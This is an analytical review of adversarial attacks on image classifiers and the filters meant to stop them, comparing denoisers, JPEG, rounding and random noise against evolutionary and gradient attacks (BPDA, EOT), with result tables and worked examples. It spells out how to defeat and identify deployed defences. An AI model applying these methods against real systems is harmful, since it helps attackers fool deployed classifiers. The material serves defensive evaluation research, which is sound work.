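| Attack | MNIST: HGD | MNIST: ARN | CIFAR-10: HGD | CIFAR-10: ARN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 1.2% | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| PGD, as in training | 1.9% | 1.9% | 39.4% | 38.7% |
| AutoAttack | 2.4% | 2.4% | 42.3% | 38.9% |
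| Carlini and Wagner | 1.7% | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| JSMA | 50.6% | 16.8% | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| PGD, larger budget | 75.8% | 15.3% | 58.0% | 49.5% |
| Spatial transformation | 21.3% | 9.1% | 42.9% | 36.8% |

On MNIST, HGD handles unfamiliar attacks well if their noise resembles PGD's, as with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two refined forms of PGD. It fails on JSMA, which makes a few strong changes, and fails even more often on PGD itself when the budget grows. An attacker can therefore defeat such a denoiser by adding more of the same noise, without a new method.

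ARN improves a lot on both weak points for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 its advantage is mostly between 1 and 9 percentage points, and with either denoiser, the classifier still gets more than a third of the images wrong under the attack used in training. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which neither denoiser was trained on, does much less damage. It looks for the smallest change that works, so it probably leaves less noise to remove. The strength of the noise seems to matter more here than whether a denoiser was trained on the attack. ARN also reduces the success of the spatial transformation attack by a useful amount on both datasets, although that attack shifts pixels slightly rather than adding noise in the usual sense.

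### Denoisers from 2025

More recent denoisers use larger networks. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) combined a transformer with wavelets, which split an image into one coarse version and three sets of fine detail. They found most of the perturbation in the detail. Photographs have so little fine detail that even weak noise distorts it badly, so this result may not contradict the mainly low-frequency noise that Chitic and colleagues found in BIM. White noise spreads evenly over the four parts, so three quarters of its energy would fall into the detail. The denoiser might therefore work well on evolved noise, but Pramanick and colleagues tested it only on four gradient attacks.

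Their defence has two stages. They train the denoiser, freeze it, and then retrain the classifier on denoised images. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with 92.1% accuracy before any attack, the results were:

| Attack | Denoiser alone | Denoiser and retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.7% | 84.1% |
| PGD | 74.8% | 83.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| BIM | 73.3% | 83.9% |

MI-FGSM, which Gupta and colleagues call MBIM, is BIM with momentum. Retraining contributes 8 to 15 points, so the headline figures reflect both the filter and the retraining. On CIFAR-10, the training noise was also three times as strong as the test noise, at 0.15 against 0.05. The paper doesn't name the attack that produced the training noise, so it's unclear which of the four results show transfer to an unfamiliar attack.

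Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, trained a small autoencoder to reproduce only clean traffic pictures, hoping it would fail to reproduce noise. They then added Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, to 999 pictures and ran a detector that draws boxes around objects. The detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.289 to 0.164. The autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering only 5% of the loss. When boxes had to be placed precisely to count, the autoencoder lowered the score further, from 0.168 to 0.160.

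The training objective partly explains this. If d is always zero, the ideal network returns its input unchanged, noise included. Only a tight bottleneck could force it to drop anything, and this network's middle layer holds 1.28 million numbers for an input picture of 480,000. It presumably still loses fine detail, because it halves the resolution and then enlarges the result, but Perlin noise is smooth enough to survive that. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer is a weak design and that they tested only one noise setting. Their result still suggests that coarse, blotchy perturbations, such as those from GenAttack's smaller grid, could be difficult for a simple autoencoder to remove.

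### Training on one attack, testing on another

In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison. They treated attacked and clean pictures as two styles and trained a network to translate the first into the second. Its loss combines the pixel error, the difference between features in a separate pre-trained network, and the output of an opposing network trained to detect restored pictures patch by patch.

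They trained six versions on ImageNet, each on one attack, and tested every version on seven attacks against an Inception-v3 classifier. The attacker was unaware of the filter. This is the accuracy for four of the versions:

| Test attack | No filter | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on Carlini and Wagner | Trained on AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
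| FGSM | 25.8% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| PGD | 2.4% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0% | 67.4% | 66.9% | 70.1% | 66.0% |
| AutoAttack | 0.5% | 54.6% | 27.8% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 70.3% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 72.1% |

Most of the protection carries over to other attacks. A network trained on PGD restores 73.8% of DeepFool's pictures, more than it restores for PGD itself. The exception is AutoAttack, where the same network restores only 27.8%, and the cause of this drop is unclear. One possible cause is Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four parts, because it is a black-box search that changes random square patches using only the model's scores, and the denoiser was trained on gradient-based noise. However, AutoAttack usually passes a picture to the next part only if the earlier ones have failed, and its gradient attacks probably fooled nearly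 every undefended picture first. The two ARN datasets also show almost no gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

Training one network on all six attacks is the safer choice. That network scored between 63.8% and 71.6% on the six, averaging about 69%, while six specialists, each tested on its own attack, averaged about 71%. The defender loses about two points on familiar attacks but avoids results as low as 27.8%. On DeepFool, which none of the networks had seen, the combined network scored 72.3%, about the same as the specialists.

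On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 89.6% of clean pictures right but 94.6% of pictures that the network had restored after an FGSM attack. This is puzzling because attacking and repairing a picture shouldn't make it easier to recognise. However, FGSM calculates its noise from the correct label, so the noise carries some information about that label, and a network that has seen enough pairs might learn to use it. If so, part of the network's success comes from information that the attack added unintentionally, and an attack that works towards a random wrong label would add much less of it.

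Zhang and colleagues also noticed that saving attacked pictures and loading them again improved accuracy, even in a lossless format. To avoid this effect, they passed the raw pixel values to every defence. The improvement suggests that some of these perturbations were fragile, so the recovery rates may be weaker evidence of how well the defences handle stubborn noise.

### The missing test for evolved noise

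None of these experiments trained a denoiser on noise from a genetic algorithm and then tested it on unfamiliar attacks. No published study seems to have done so, although a limited search could easily miss one. The Patch Selection Denoiser comes closest, but in reverse, since it learned from random specks and removed evolved ones. The evidence on dense noise comes from gradient attacks, whose noise differs from evolved noise in its spectrum and spread of sizes.

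Even so, the results suggest that a denoiser trained on GenAttack's fine speckle would probably handle other fine speckle of about the same strength, whatever search produced it. It would probably do worse against a larger budget, as HGD did with PGD, and could easily miss a single bright pixel, as the ideal filter does in the calculation above. The coarse-grid version of GenAttack might be the most revealing test, because it changes mainly the representation and leaves the search almost the same. If a denoiser trained on the fine version also removed the coarse version's noise, it would have learned something about the search itself. If it failed, a defender could skip the 40 million evaluations and train on random noise of the right shape.

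## Evolutionary attacks that search with the filter in place

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction round values, so a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves their output unchanged. Such filters have no useful gradient, but an evolutionary attack doesn't need one, because it only ranks candidates by the scores of f(g(x + d)). A candidate's noise improves its rank only if it gets through the filter and moves the scores in the attacker's favor, and that noise is passed on to the next generation.

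### Four values and an averaging filter

Suppose an image x has four values, all 0.5, and a classifier has the weights w = (3, −1, 3, −1). The classifier's score is w·x − 1.7, which is 0.3 for this image, and its answer is correct as long as the score is positive. The filter replaces each value with the average of that value and the next, and pairs the last value with the first. The attacker may change each value by at most 0.1.

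The best perturbation against the classifier alone is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). It lowers the values with weight 3 and raises those with weight −1, which reduces the score by 0.8, to −0.5. The filter removes this perturbation by averaging each value with a neighbour that moved the other way, so the classifier receives the clean image and the score stays at 0.3.

The filter splits each change equally between two positions, one with weight 3 and one with weight −1. Each change therefore counts with a weight of 1, and the score of the filtered image is

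0.3 + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄

If the attacker lowers all four values by 0.1, this falls to −0.1 and the answer flips. An evolutionary attack can get there without knowing the weights or the filter. Suppose it starts with three random candidates:

| Candidate | d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ | Score without the filter | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.08, +0.05, −0.06, +0.07 | −0.24 | 0.28 |
| B | −0.05, −0.07, +0.02, −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
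| C | +0.03, −0.02, −0.09, −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A search on the bare classifier would stop at A, which already fools it. With the filter in place A is the worst of the three, so B and C are the likelier parents. A child with its first two values from B and its last two from C scores 0.05. If a mutation then lowers its last value from −0.04 to −0.10, the score is −0.01 and the attack has succeeded. (The same child leaves the bare classifier's answer correct, with a score of 0.05.)

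The filter still gives some real protection, since it raises the change needed to fool the classifier from just over 0.0375 per value to just over 0.075. At a budget of 0.1, an image with a starting score of 0.5 would be safe with the filter but not without it, because no perturbation within that budget can lower the filtered score by more than 0.4. A search through the filter can measure this gain, whereas the test with the alternating perturbation suggests that the filter stops everything.

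### GenAttack against rounding, JPEG and random pixels

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack on systems with three of the filters from *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They also attacked a classifier with ensemble adversarial training, whose designers had added perturbations made on other networks to its training data. The attacks were targeted, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and a million on ImageNet:

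| Defence | L∞ budget | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 | 89% | 23,822 |
| Total variation minimisation | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 | – | – |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | – | – | 95% | 21,966 |

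Bit-depth reduction made the attack about three and a half times as expensive on CIFAR-10 and half as expensive again on ImageNet, but it saved very few images. The arithmetic of rounding explains why. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the filter keeps three bits, its levels are 36 steps apart, and the attacker can push about 70% of all values across a rounding boundary. Each crossing then changes the filtered picture by 36 steps, almost three times the budget. (The paper says that it reduced three bits, which might also mean that five remained. The levels would then be only 8 steps apart, and the attacker could move every value to another level.)

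Rounding weakens an attack much more if it relies on tiny steps, as ZOO does. ZOO's success rate on ImageNet was 18% without a defence, 8% with bit-depth reduction and 0% with JPEG compression.

The JPEG row is harder to interpret because its budget is three times as large. A change of 0.15 is 38 steps of brightness, which people can often see. Alzantot and colleagues give no JPEG result at 0.05, so compression may have protected many images at that budget, and the attack may have needed the larger one to succeed.

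Total variation minimisation chooses pixels at random, so the same image gets a different score each time. Alzantot and colleagues therefore sent every candidate 32 times and used the average score as its fitness. The median attack needed 5,888 such averages, or 188,416 queries. That is more than the stated limit, which presumably counted averages rather than queries in this test.

They counted a success only if the system gave the target label three times in a row. An image that gets this label half the time passes the check once in eight tries, so the 70% may include some unreliable successes if the search continued after a failed check. The defended classifier was also weak. Without retraining, the filter cut its accuracy on clean images from 80% to 40%.

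### NATTACK and thirteen published defences

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, attacked a much wider range of defences with a single algorithm. The distribution that NATTACK evolves is bell-shaped, and each round moves its mean μ as follows:

1. Draw 300 random directions ε₁, …, ε₃₀₀ and form the candidates μ + σεᵢ, with σ = 0.1.
2. Turn each candidate into an image and cut its difference from the original back to the budget.
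3. Send the images to the defended system and compute a loss for each, which is lower the closer the system is to a wrong answer.
4. Subtract the average loss from each loss and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Move μ away from the directions with high standardised losses and towards those with low ones.

Suppose the search is over a single number, and the direction +1 gives a loss of 0.4 and the direction −1 a loss of 0.2. The standardised losses are +1 and −1, and with the paper's step size of 0.008 the mean moves by −0.08. If a filter shrank both losses to a tenth of their size, the standardised losses and the step would not change. A filter that only weakens the effect of every perturbation therefore doesn't slow this search, although it may leave no successful perturbation within the budget.

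The standard run has up to 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries, per image. When it failed on an image, Li and colleagues adjusted the step size and the number of samples and tried again, so the success rates include these retries. Any wrong label counted as a success. NATTACK fooled six of the thirteen defences on every image and five more on over 90% of images. The table shows the four defences that process the input before an ImageNet classifier, with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for comparison. QL is an older attack that uses an evolution strategy to estimate gradients.

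| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | NATTACK | QL | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser (HGD) | 79.1% | 95.5% | – | – |
| Random resizing and padding | 77.8% | 96.5% | 45.9% | 6.7% |
| Input transformations | 77.6% | 100% | 66.5% | 38.3% |
| Pixel deflection | 69.1% | 100% | 8.5% | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.9% | 40.3% | 16.9% |

Pixel deflection replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then smooths the picture. The attack on it had an L∞ budget of 0.015, and the attack on the input transformations had an L2 budget. Attacks on the other three defences had an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, twice what Liao and colleagues allowed in their own test of HGD.

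None of the filters performed nearly as well as adversarial training. The comparison is rough because adversarial training was tested on smaller images and a different network, but the dataset alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 percentage points.

The QL column shows that testing a filter against only one attack can overstate its strength. A defender who had run only QL against pixel deflection would have reported that it stopped more than 90% of evolutionary attacks. Li and colleagues traced the difference between the two attacks, using a defence that combines a coarse re-encoding of pixel values with adversarial training. QL fooled this defence on 42.3% of images. Including the clipping to the budget in the function that the search evaluates raised the rate to 54.7%. Passing the candidates through a smooth function that keeps pixel values in range then raised it to 83.3%, and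 standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%. All three are small code changes that require no knowledge of the defence.

Alzantot and colleagues wrote that many gradient-estimating attacks can't be applied directly to filters without gradients. QL's 66.5% success rate against the input transformations suggests that this claim is too strong. An attack like QL compares the scores of images that differ by random noise in every pixel, and with enough noise some pixel values always cross a rounding boundary.

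### Breeding images against a known filter

Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, in *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, report the experiment with five filters described earlier and then turn the best of the five into part of the attack. This was the unsharp mask followed by the median. The new fitness is

A × (target score without the filter + target score with the filter) − B × distance from the original

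where A and B set the balance between the two aims. A run succeeded only if both target scores reached 0.95 within 7,000 generations. The attacker in this experiment knows the filter and can query the classifier with and without it, which is more than a search through a deployed system requires.

With the filter in the fitness function, 862 of 900 runs succeeded on the original ten photographs (ten runs for each of the 90 combinations of photograph and target), compared with 869 without it. In the larger test, with 500 photographs and one run per target, the success rate fell from 98% to 88%. The average search time rose from 80 to 243 seconds per image.

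The filter blocked the attack for a few targets. When the attack ignored the filter, it took an average of 309 generations to get a photograph of a horse classified as a "ship". When the fitness function included the filter, all ten runs for this pair failed. The same happened for a plane with the target "deer" and a bird with the target "car". This matters to an attacker who needs one of these labels, but one who only wants a wrong answer can choose another target, since at least eight targets still worked for every photograph.

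Chitic and colleagues then passed one resistant image for each of the 87 successful combinations through all five filters. From their counts one can compare these with the ordinary evolved images:

| Filter | Ordinary images back in original class (of 90) | Resistant images back in original class (of 87) | Ordinary images keeping the target label | Resistant images keeping the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
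| Inverse | 27 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Gaussian blur | 48 | 39 | 8 | 16 |
| Median | 71 | 6 | 3 | 77 |
| Unsharp mask | 3 | 9 | 86 | 73 |
| Unsharp mask, then median | 79 | 0 | 3 | 87 |

The median filter's protection collapsed along with the combination's, presumably because the median is the second half of the combination. The blur held up much better. It had restored 47 of 54 ordinary attacked images whose clean versions it left recognisable, and it still restored 38 of 52 resistant ones. Noise evolved to survive one filter evidently also survives closely related filters, but an unrelated filter may remove much of it.

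The alarm that compares the label before and after filtering would also miss all of these images if it used the unsharp mask and median, because they get the target label both times. An alarm based on the blur would still catch 71 of 87.

The search keeps 160 candidates and evaluates each one twice per generation, once with the filter and once without. The reported averages for the 500 photographs range from 1,250 to 2,404 generations, which works out to roughly 400,000 to 770,000 evaluations per image. GenAttack needs only thousands on the same dataset, partly because it stops as soon as the label changes and doesn't wait for a score of 0.95.

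### Photo filters that evade a detector

An attacker can also include a detector in the fitness function. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* does this with two nested evolutionary searches. The outer search chooses a sequence of Instagram-style photo filters, and the inner one sets the intensity and strength of each. One sequence has to work on all images, so the attacker runs the search once and needs no queries for new images.

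The search aims for a high share of wrong answers from the classifier and a low share of alarms from the detector. It scores candidates on each goal separately, favors those that no other candidate beats on both, and keeps a range of compromises among these. The detector, from *Feature Squeezing*, compares the classifier's scores on an image before and after reducing it to 5 bits and smoothing it.

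The attacker used 200 CIFAR-10 images for the search and tested the result on 9,800 others. Three versions of the inner search produced these results:

| Inner search | Wrong answers on test images | Share of these that the detector caught |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 63.7% | 3.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.8% | 3.4% |
| Random changes with a tournament | 56.3% | 4.5% |

Feature squeezing's designers had reported a detection rate of 84.5% on CIFAR-10 across several other attacks. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from evolution. The best sequences used each of the five available filters once, so the outer search had only 120 orders to choose from. In the inner search, random changes did nearly as well as a genetic algorithm. The reported tests also don't include the same search without the detector in its fitness function. Photo filters shift colour and contrast smoothly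 across the picture, and smoothing may hardly affect such changes even if the attacker ignores the detector. The attack also has no limit on the size of the change, so its images aren't comparable with those of GenAttack or NATTACK.

### What newer work adds

All these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so they do not cover the denoisers of 2025. Comparable tests on newer filters are hard to find. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pramanick and colleagues report an evolutionary attack on their denoisers, so the number of queries one would need is unknown. But the search makes no assumption about how the filter works, and it broke HGD, which is also a trained denoiser. A larger trained denoiser would have to work quite differently from HGD to stop it.

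Recent work on evolutionary attacks has gone in other directions. In their 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues describe a shift towards attacks that need less feedback, such as only the top label, and towards prompts and AI agents as targets. They also describe co-evolution, in which a population of attacks and a population of defences take turns evolving. Each side's fitness depends on the other's current state, so every improvement on one side changes the problem the other has to solve.

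After an attacker evolves noise against a fixed filter, the defender could retrain the filter on the noise that got through, and the attacker would then search again. The filter would no longer depend on perturbations collected in advance, but each round would need a new set of slow evolutionary attacks.

### Making the scores unreliable

A defender can disrupt the ranking by adding a little random noise to every input. If the noise makes the scores fluctuate, the attacker can't easily tell whether a mutation helped or scored well by chance.

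Suppose the noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05, and one candidate is truly better than another by 0.01. If the attacker sends each candidate n times and compares the averages, the difference between them has a standard error of

0.05 × √(2/n)

If the noise is normally distributed, an attacker who queries each candidate once faces a standard error of 0.07 and picks the better candidate only about 56% of the time. With 32 queries each, the number GenAttack used against total variation minimisation, this rises to 79%. With 200 queries each, the true difference is two standard errors wide and the attacker is right about 98% of the time. At that rate, a GenAttack run with 804 evaluations would need about 160,000 queries.

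That is an upper estimate, since a search doesn't need to get every comparison right. An advantage of 56 to 44 adds up over many generations. NATTACK also partly averages out random errors without sending any image twice, because each step combines the losses of 300 different candidates. This may be why it fooled random resizing and padding on 96.5% of images. Randomness still slowed it down. Its success rate against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, eventually reached 100% but climbed much more slowly than on an undefended network.

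The attacker can also take larger steps. The number of queries needed for two standard errors is 8s²/Δ², where s is the standard deviation of the score and Δ the true difference. If a mutation twice as large makes Δ twice as large, the cost falls to a quarter. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, arrive at a similar relation for attacks that estimate gradients. If ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ the size of the attacker's trial steps, their upper bound on the expected number of queries grows with

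(ν/μ + √2/2)²

The bound is about six times its noise-free value when the two sizes are equal, and about 65 times that value when the defender's noise is five times as large. Because this is an upper bound on what the attack needs, the measured effect can be much smaller. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy behind QL almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01. They conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of small noise.

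Larger steps also make the attacker's estimate of which way to move less precise. When Qin and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the evolution strategy's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8%, apparently without any defence in place. So the attacker can only enlarge its steps so far to counter a stronger defence.

The defender's limit is accuracy on clean images. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured it for bell-shaped noise on pixel values between 0 and 1:

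| Standard deviation of the noise | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.01 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 0.02 | 87.6% | 73.9% |

Noise of 0.01 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, far less than most of the filters described earlier. Byun and colleagues report that small noise defends effectively against eight query attacks, four that use scores and four that use only labels. Qin and colleagues briefly retrain the classifier on noisy images so that they can use stronger noise. They also combine noise with adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy by up to 23.1% against Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the network's hidden layers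 instead of the input. They report that this also reduces accuracy only slightly and requires no adversarial training.

Both of the earlier papers consider an attacker who averages over repeated queries. Qin and colleagues find that averaging has a limited effect. Byun and colleagues point out that it uses many queries, and argue that the average may be wrong anyway. Their example is the function F(x) = x·x. At x = 0 its true value is 0, but if noise of standard deviation σ is added to each of the k values in x, the average is kσ². For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.01, the error is about 15.

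This second argument fails for an attack that ranks candidates. At any other x the average is x·x + kσ², so the noise adds the same 15 to every candidate and their order doesn't change. More generally, the attacker doesn't need to recover the noiseless classifier's score, because the deployed system adds noise to every input and the attacker wants to change that system's average behaviour.

A defender could recover some accuracy by classifying several noisy copies of each input and returning the majority answer. Qin and colleagues point out that this also helps the attacker, who no longer needs to repeat queries to average out the noise. The protection depends on each answer being unreliable, which is a problem for honest users who need the same picture to get the same answer every time.

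This kind of noise therefore mostly delays the attacker. It could help a lot where an operator limits queries or charges for them, but very little where an attacker can send hundreds of thousands.

### Finding out which filter is there

Hiding the filter also makes the attack harder. Li and colleagues found that most images evolved against one defended network didn't fool the others, and the blur removed much of the noise that Chitic and colleagues had evolved against the median filter. An attacker who prepares the perturbation on a local copy with the wrong filter may well fail. Searching on the deployed system avoids this problem but wastes queries on changes that the filter removes.

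Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured this waste for label-only attacks in *Preprocessors Matter!*. A single ordinary preprocessing step before the classifier, such as resizing the image, made leading attacks up to seven times less effective. These attacks were designed for classifiers without preprocessing and used many queries on differences that the preprocessing erased.

They identified the preprocessing first and then used that knowledge in the attack. This is possible because a filter maps many different inputs to the same output. In the four-value example, the clean image and the one with the changes (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) are identical after the averaging filter, so both score 0.3. Without the filter, the changed image would score −0.5, so one extra query is enough to tell whether the filter is present.

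An attacker with a list of likely filters can build, for each one, a pair of different images that the filter would make identical. If the system isn't random and gives the two images different scores, it isn't using that filter. When only labels are available, the attacker first has to find an image so close to the border between two classes that the slightest difference after filtering would change the label. A random filter makes every comparison uncertain, so the attacker has to query each pair repeatedly.

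Knowing the filter makes the search much smaller. In the example, only the sum of the four changes affects the filtered score, so the attacker can vary one number instead of four. Sitawarin and colleagues needed only a few hundred queries to identify the preprocessing, and their attacks were then about as effective as on the classifier without preprocessing. The median GenAttack run on an undefended CIFAR-10 network takes more queries than that, so keeping an ordinary filter secret adds relatively few queries to an attack. A denoiser trained privately by the defender would be harder to identify, since it won't be among the known filters an attacker can test for, but the attacker can still search through it without identifying it.

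## Gradient attacks on filters, and how a filter should be tested

An evolutionary attacker gets one score per query and has to find by trial and error which changes help. An attacker who has the filter, the classifier and their parameters can compute the effect of every pixel on the answer all at once. A filter designed for evolved noise has to face this attacker too, because attackers don't have to use a genetic algorithm. If the defender puts a standard filter in front of a published classifier, the attacker can already get most of the necessary information.

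### Smooth filters are no obstacle

Write L(z) for the classifier's loss on an image z. With a filter g in front, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for the whole system:

∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(z), at z = g(x)

The last factor lists how the loss changes with each value the classifier receives. J_g(x) is a table of how each value of the filtered image changes with each value of the original, and multiplying by its transpose, marked ᵀ, carries the gradient back from the filter's output to its input. When the filter is a blur, an average or a neural network, ordinary machine learning software computes the product automatically.

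In the four-value example from the previous section, the averaging filter turns the classifier's weights from (3, −1, 3, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1). The attacker therefore needs only one gradient to learn to lower all four values, while the evolutionary search had to discover this by testing one candidate after another.

Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (*FAdeML*, 2018) tested filters of this kind on VGGNet, a convolutional network they had trained on German traffic signs. They ran three gradient attacks (L-BFGS, FGSM and BIM) in five scenarios, such as making the network read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit or a left-turn sign as a right-turn sign. The filters replaced each pixel with a local average, taken over 4 to 64 neighbours or within a radius of 1 to 5 pixels.

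Without a filter, every attack succeeded in every scenario. The attacks failed when the same images went through the averaging filters, though the network was less confident. As smoothing increased, the right class appeared among the network's top five predictions for more of the images, until the average covered about 32 neighbours or a radius of 3. The share then fell because the filter had begun to wipe out the signs themselves.

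Khalid and colleagues then included the filter in the attack. Their program adds noise, runs the picture through the filter and the network, compares the resulting probabilities with the target probabilities, and adjusts the noise. This version produced the wrong labels despite the filters, with slightly lower confidence.

The experiment shows the effect clearly but hardly measures it, since it covers five scenarios and gives no success rate over many images. The printed cost function also has a problem. It adds up the differences between two sets of top-five probabilities without taking absolute values, so the cost could be zero even when one set gives "stop" 90% and the other gives "60 km/h" 90%. The actual program presumably avoided this problem.

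HGD, the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, is a neural network, so it also has a gradient. Athalye and Carlini could therefore break it with plain PGD. A targeted version of their attack produced the chosen wrong label on every image.

A similar case is a filter against sparse perturbations that keeps only the strongest wave patterns in a picture. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 altered pixels, but they had tested it only on images that fooled the classifier without the filter. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the claim improbable from the start, since altering 25 pixels can be enough to change a person's answer. When they attacked the filter and classifier together, they needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

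### BPDA: a stand-in on the way back

With filters that round, such as bit-depth reduction, nearly every entry of J_g is zero, and so is the product. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients shattered. The loss still depends on the image, but an attacker can no longer use the gradient to determine how.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is their answer. The attacker picks a smooth function h that behaves roughly like g. On the way forward the image goes through the real filter, and on the way back the gradient goes through the stand-in:

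∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(z), at z = g(x)

Many filters return an image close to their input, so the attacker can often use h(x) = x. The table J_h is then the identity matrix and can be left out. The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies it to the unfiltered one.

For example, a filter g that rounds to the nearest fifth turns a single pixel x = 0.525 into 0.6. Suppose the classifier is right as long as its score, 3g(x) − 1.53, is positive. The score starts at 0.27, and its true gradient is zero. If the attacker treats the filter as the identity function when computing the gradient, the gradient is 3, so the attacker lowers the pixel in steps of 0.01. The score doesn't change at 0.515 or 0.505. At 0.495 the filter returns 0.4, the score drops to −0.33, and the attack succeeds.

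The real filter has to stay in the forward pass. If the attacker used the stand-in there too, the score at 0.505 would come out as −0.015, and the attack would stop one step early, on an image the defended system still classifies correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the filter in both directions either failed completely or was many times less effective. BPDA tends to need more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is slightly wrong.

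The stand-in can also be badly wrong. Suppose the attacker uses the identity as the stand-in for the four-value averaging filter. The gradient is then (3, −1, 3, −1), so the attacker lowers the first and third values and raises the others, which produces the alternating perturbation that the filter cancels. The score stays at 0.3 however many steps the attack takes, and a defender who ran only this test would report perfect robustness. The identity suits filters that round, but for filters that smooth, the attacker should use the true derivative or a stand-in that also smooths.

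### EOT: averaging over the filter's random draws

Some filters draw random numbers for every input, so the attacker's gradient belongs to a draw that the system will probably never repeat. Expectation over transformation (EOT) aims at the average over all draws instead. If t is a random filter,

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

where E is the average over the draws and t₁, …, tₙ are fresh samples. The attacker computes n gradients at each step and moves along their mean. If the filter is also non-differentiable, BPDA supplies each of the n gradients.

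Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the right sign 58% of the time, while the mean of 40 draws does about 90% of the time.

Random resizing and padding shows why a large number of possible draws offers little protection. The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 picture to a random size below 331 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 arrangements. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of these arrangements, and accuracy was still 32.8%. They called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to try every arrangement, because a random sample is enough. Athalye and colleagues drew new arrangements at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the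 system misclassified the image in all ten trials.

### The filters that fell in 2018

The same study covered *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, whose five filters are cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG, total variation minimisation and image quilting. Athalye and colleagues used EOT alone for cropping, BPDA with the identity for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods for the last two, which are random as well as non-differentiable. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for the random pixel swaps in pixel deflection. All these tests used ImageNet:

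| Filter | Obstacle to gradients | Method | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Target label reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Rounding, randomness or both | BPDA, EOT or both | over 60% (best filters) | 0% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Pixel deflection | Random pixel swaps | BPDA | – | 0% | 97% |
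| Guided denoiser (HGD) | None | Plain PGD | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |

For the attack on the input transformations, the text gives a typical change of 0.05 per pixel value, but a table in the same paper gives 0.005. The smaller number fits better, because the perturbation's L2 norm was 1% of the picture's, and the typical value in a photograph is around 0.5. If 0.005 is correct, a change of little more than one brightness step on the 0-to-255 scale defeated filters whose designers had reported over 60%.

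These filters may still have increased the smallest change an attacker needs, as the averaging filter did in the four-value example. But even doubling that minimum helps little if the change is still far too small for people to see.

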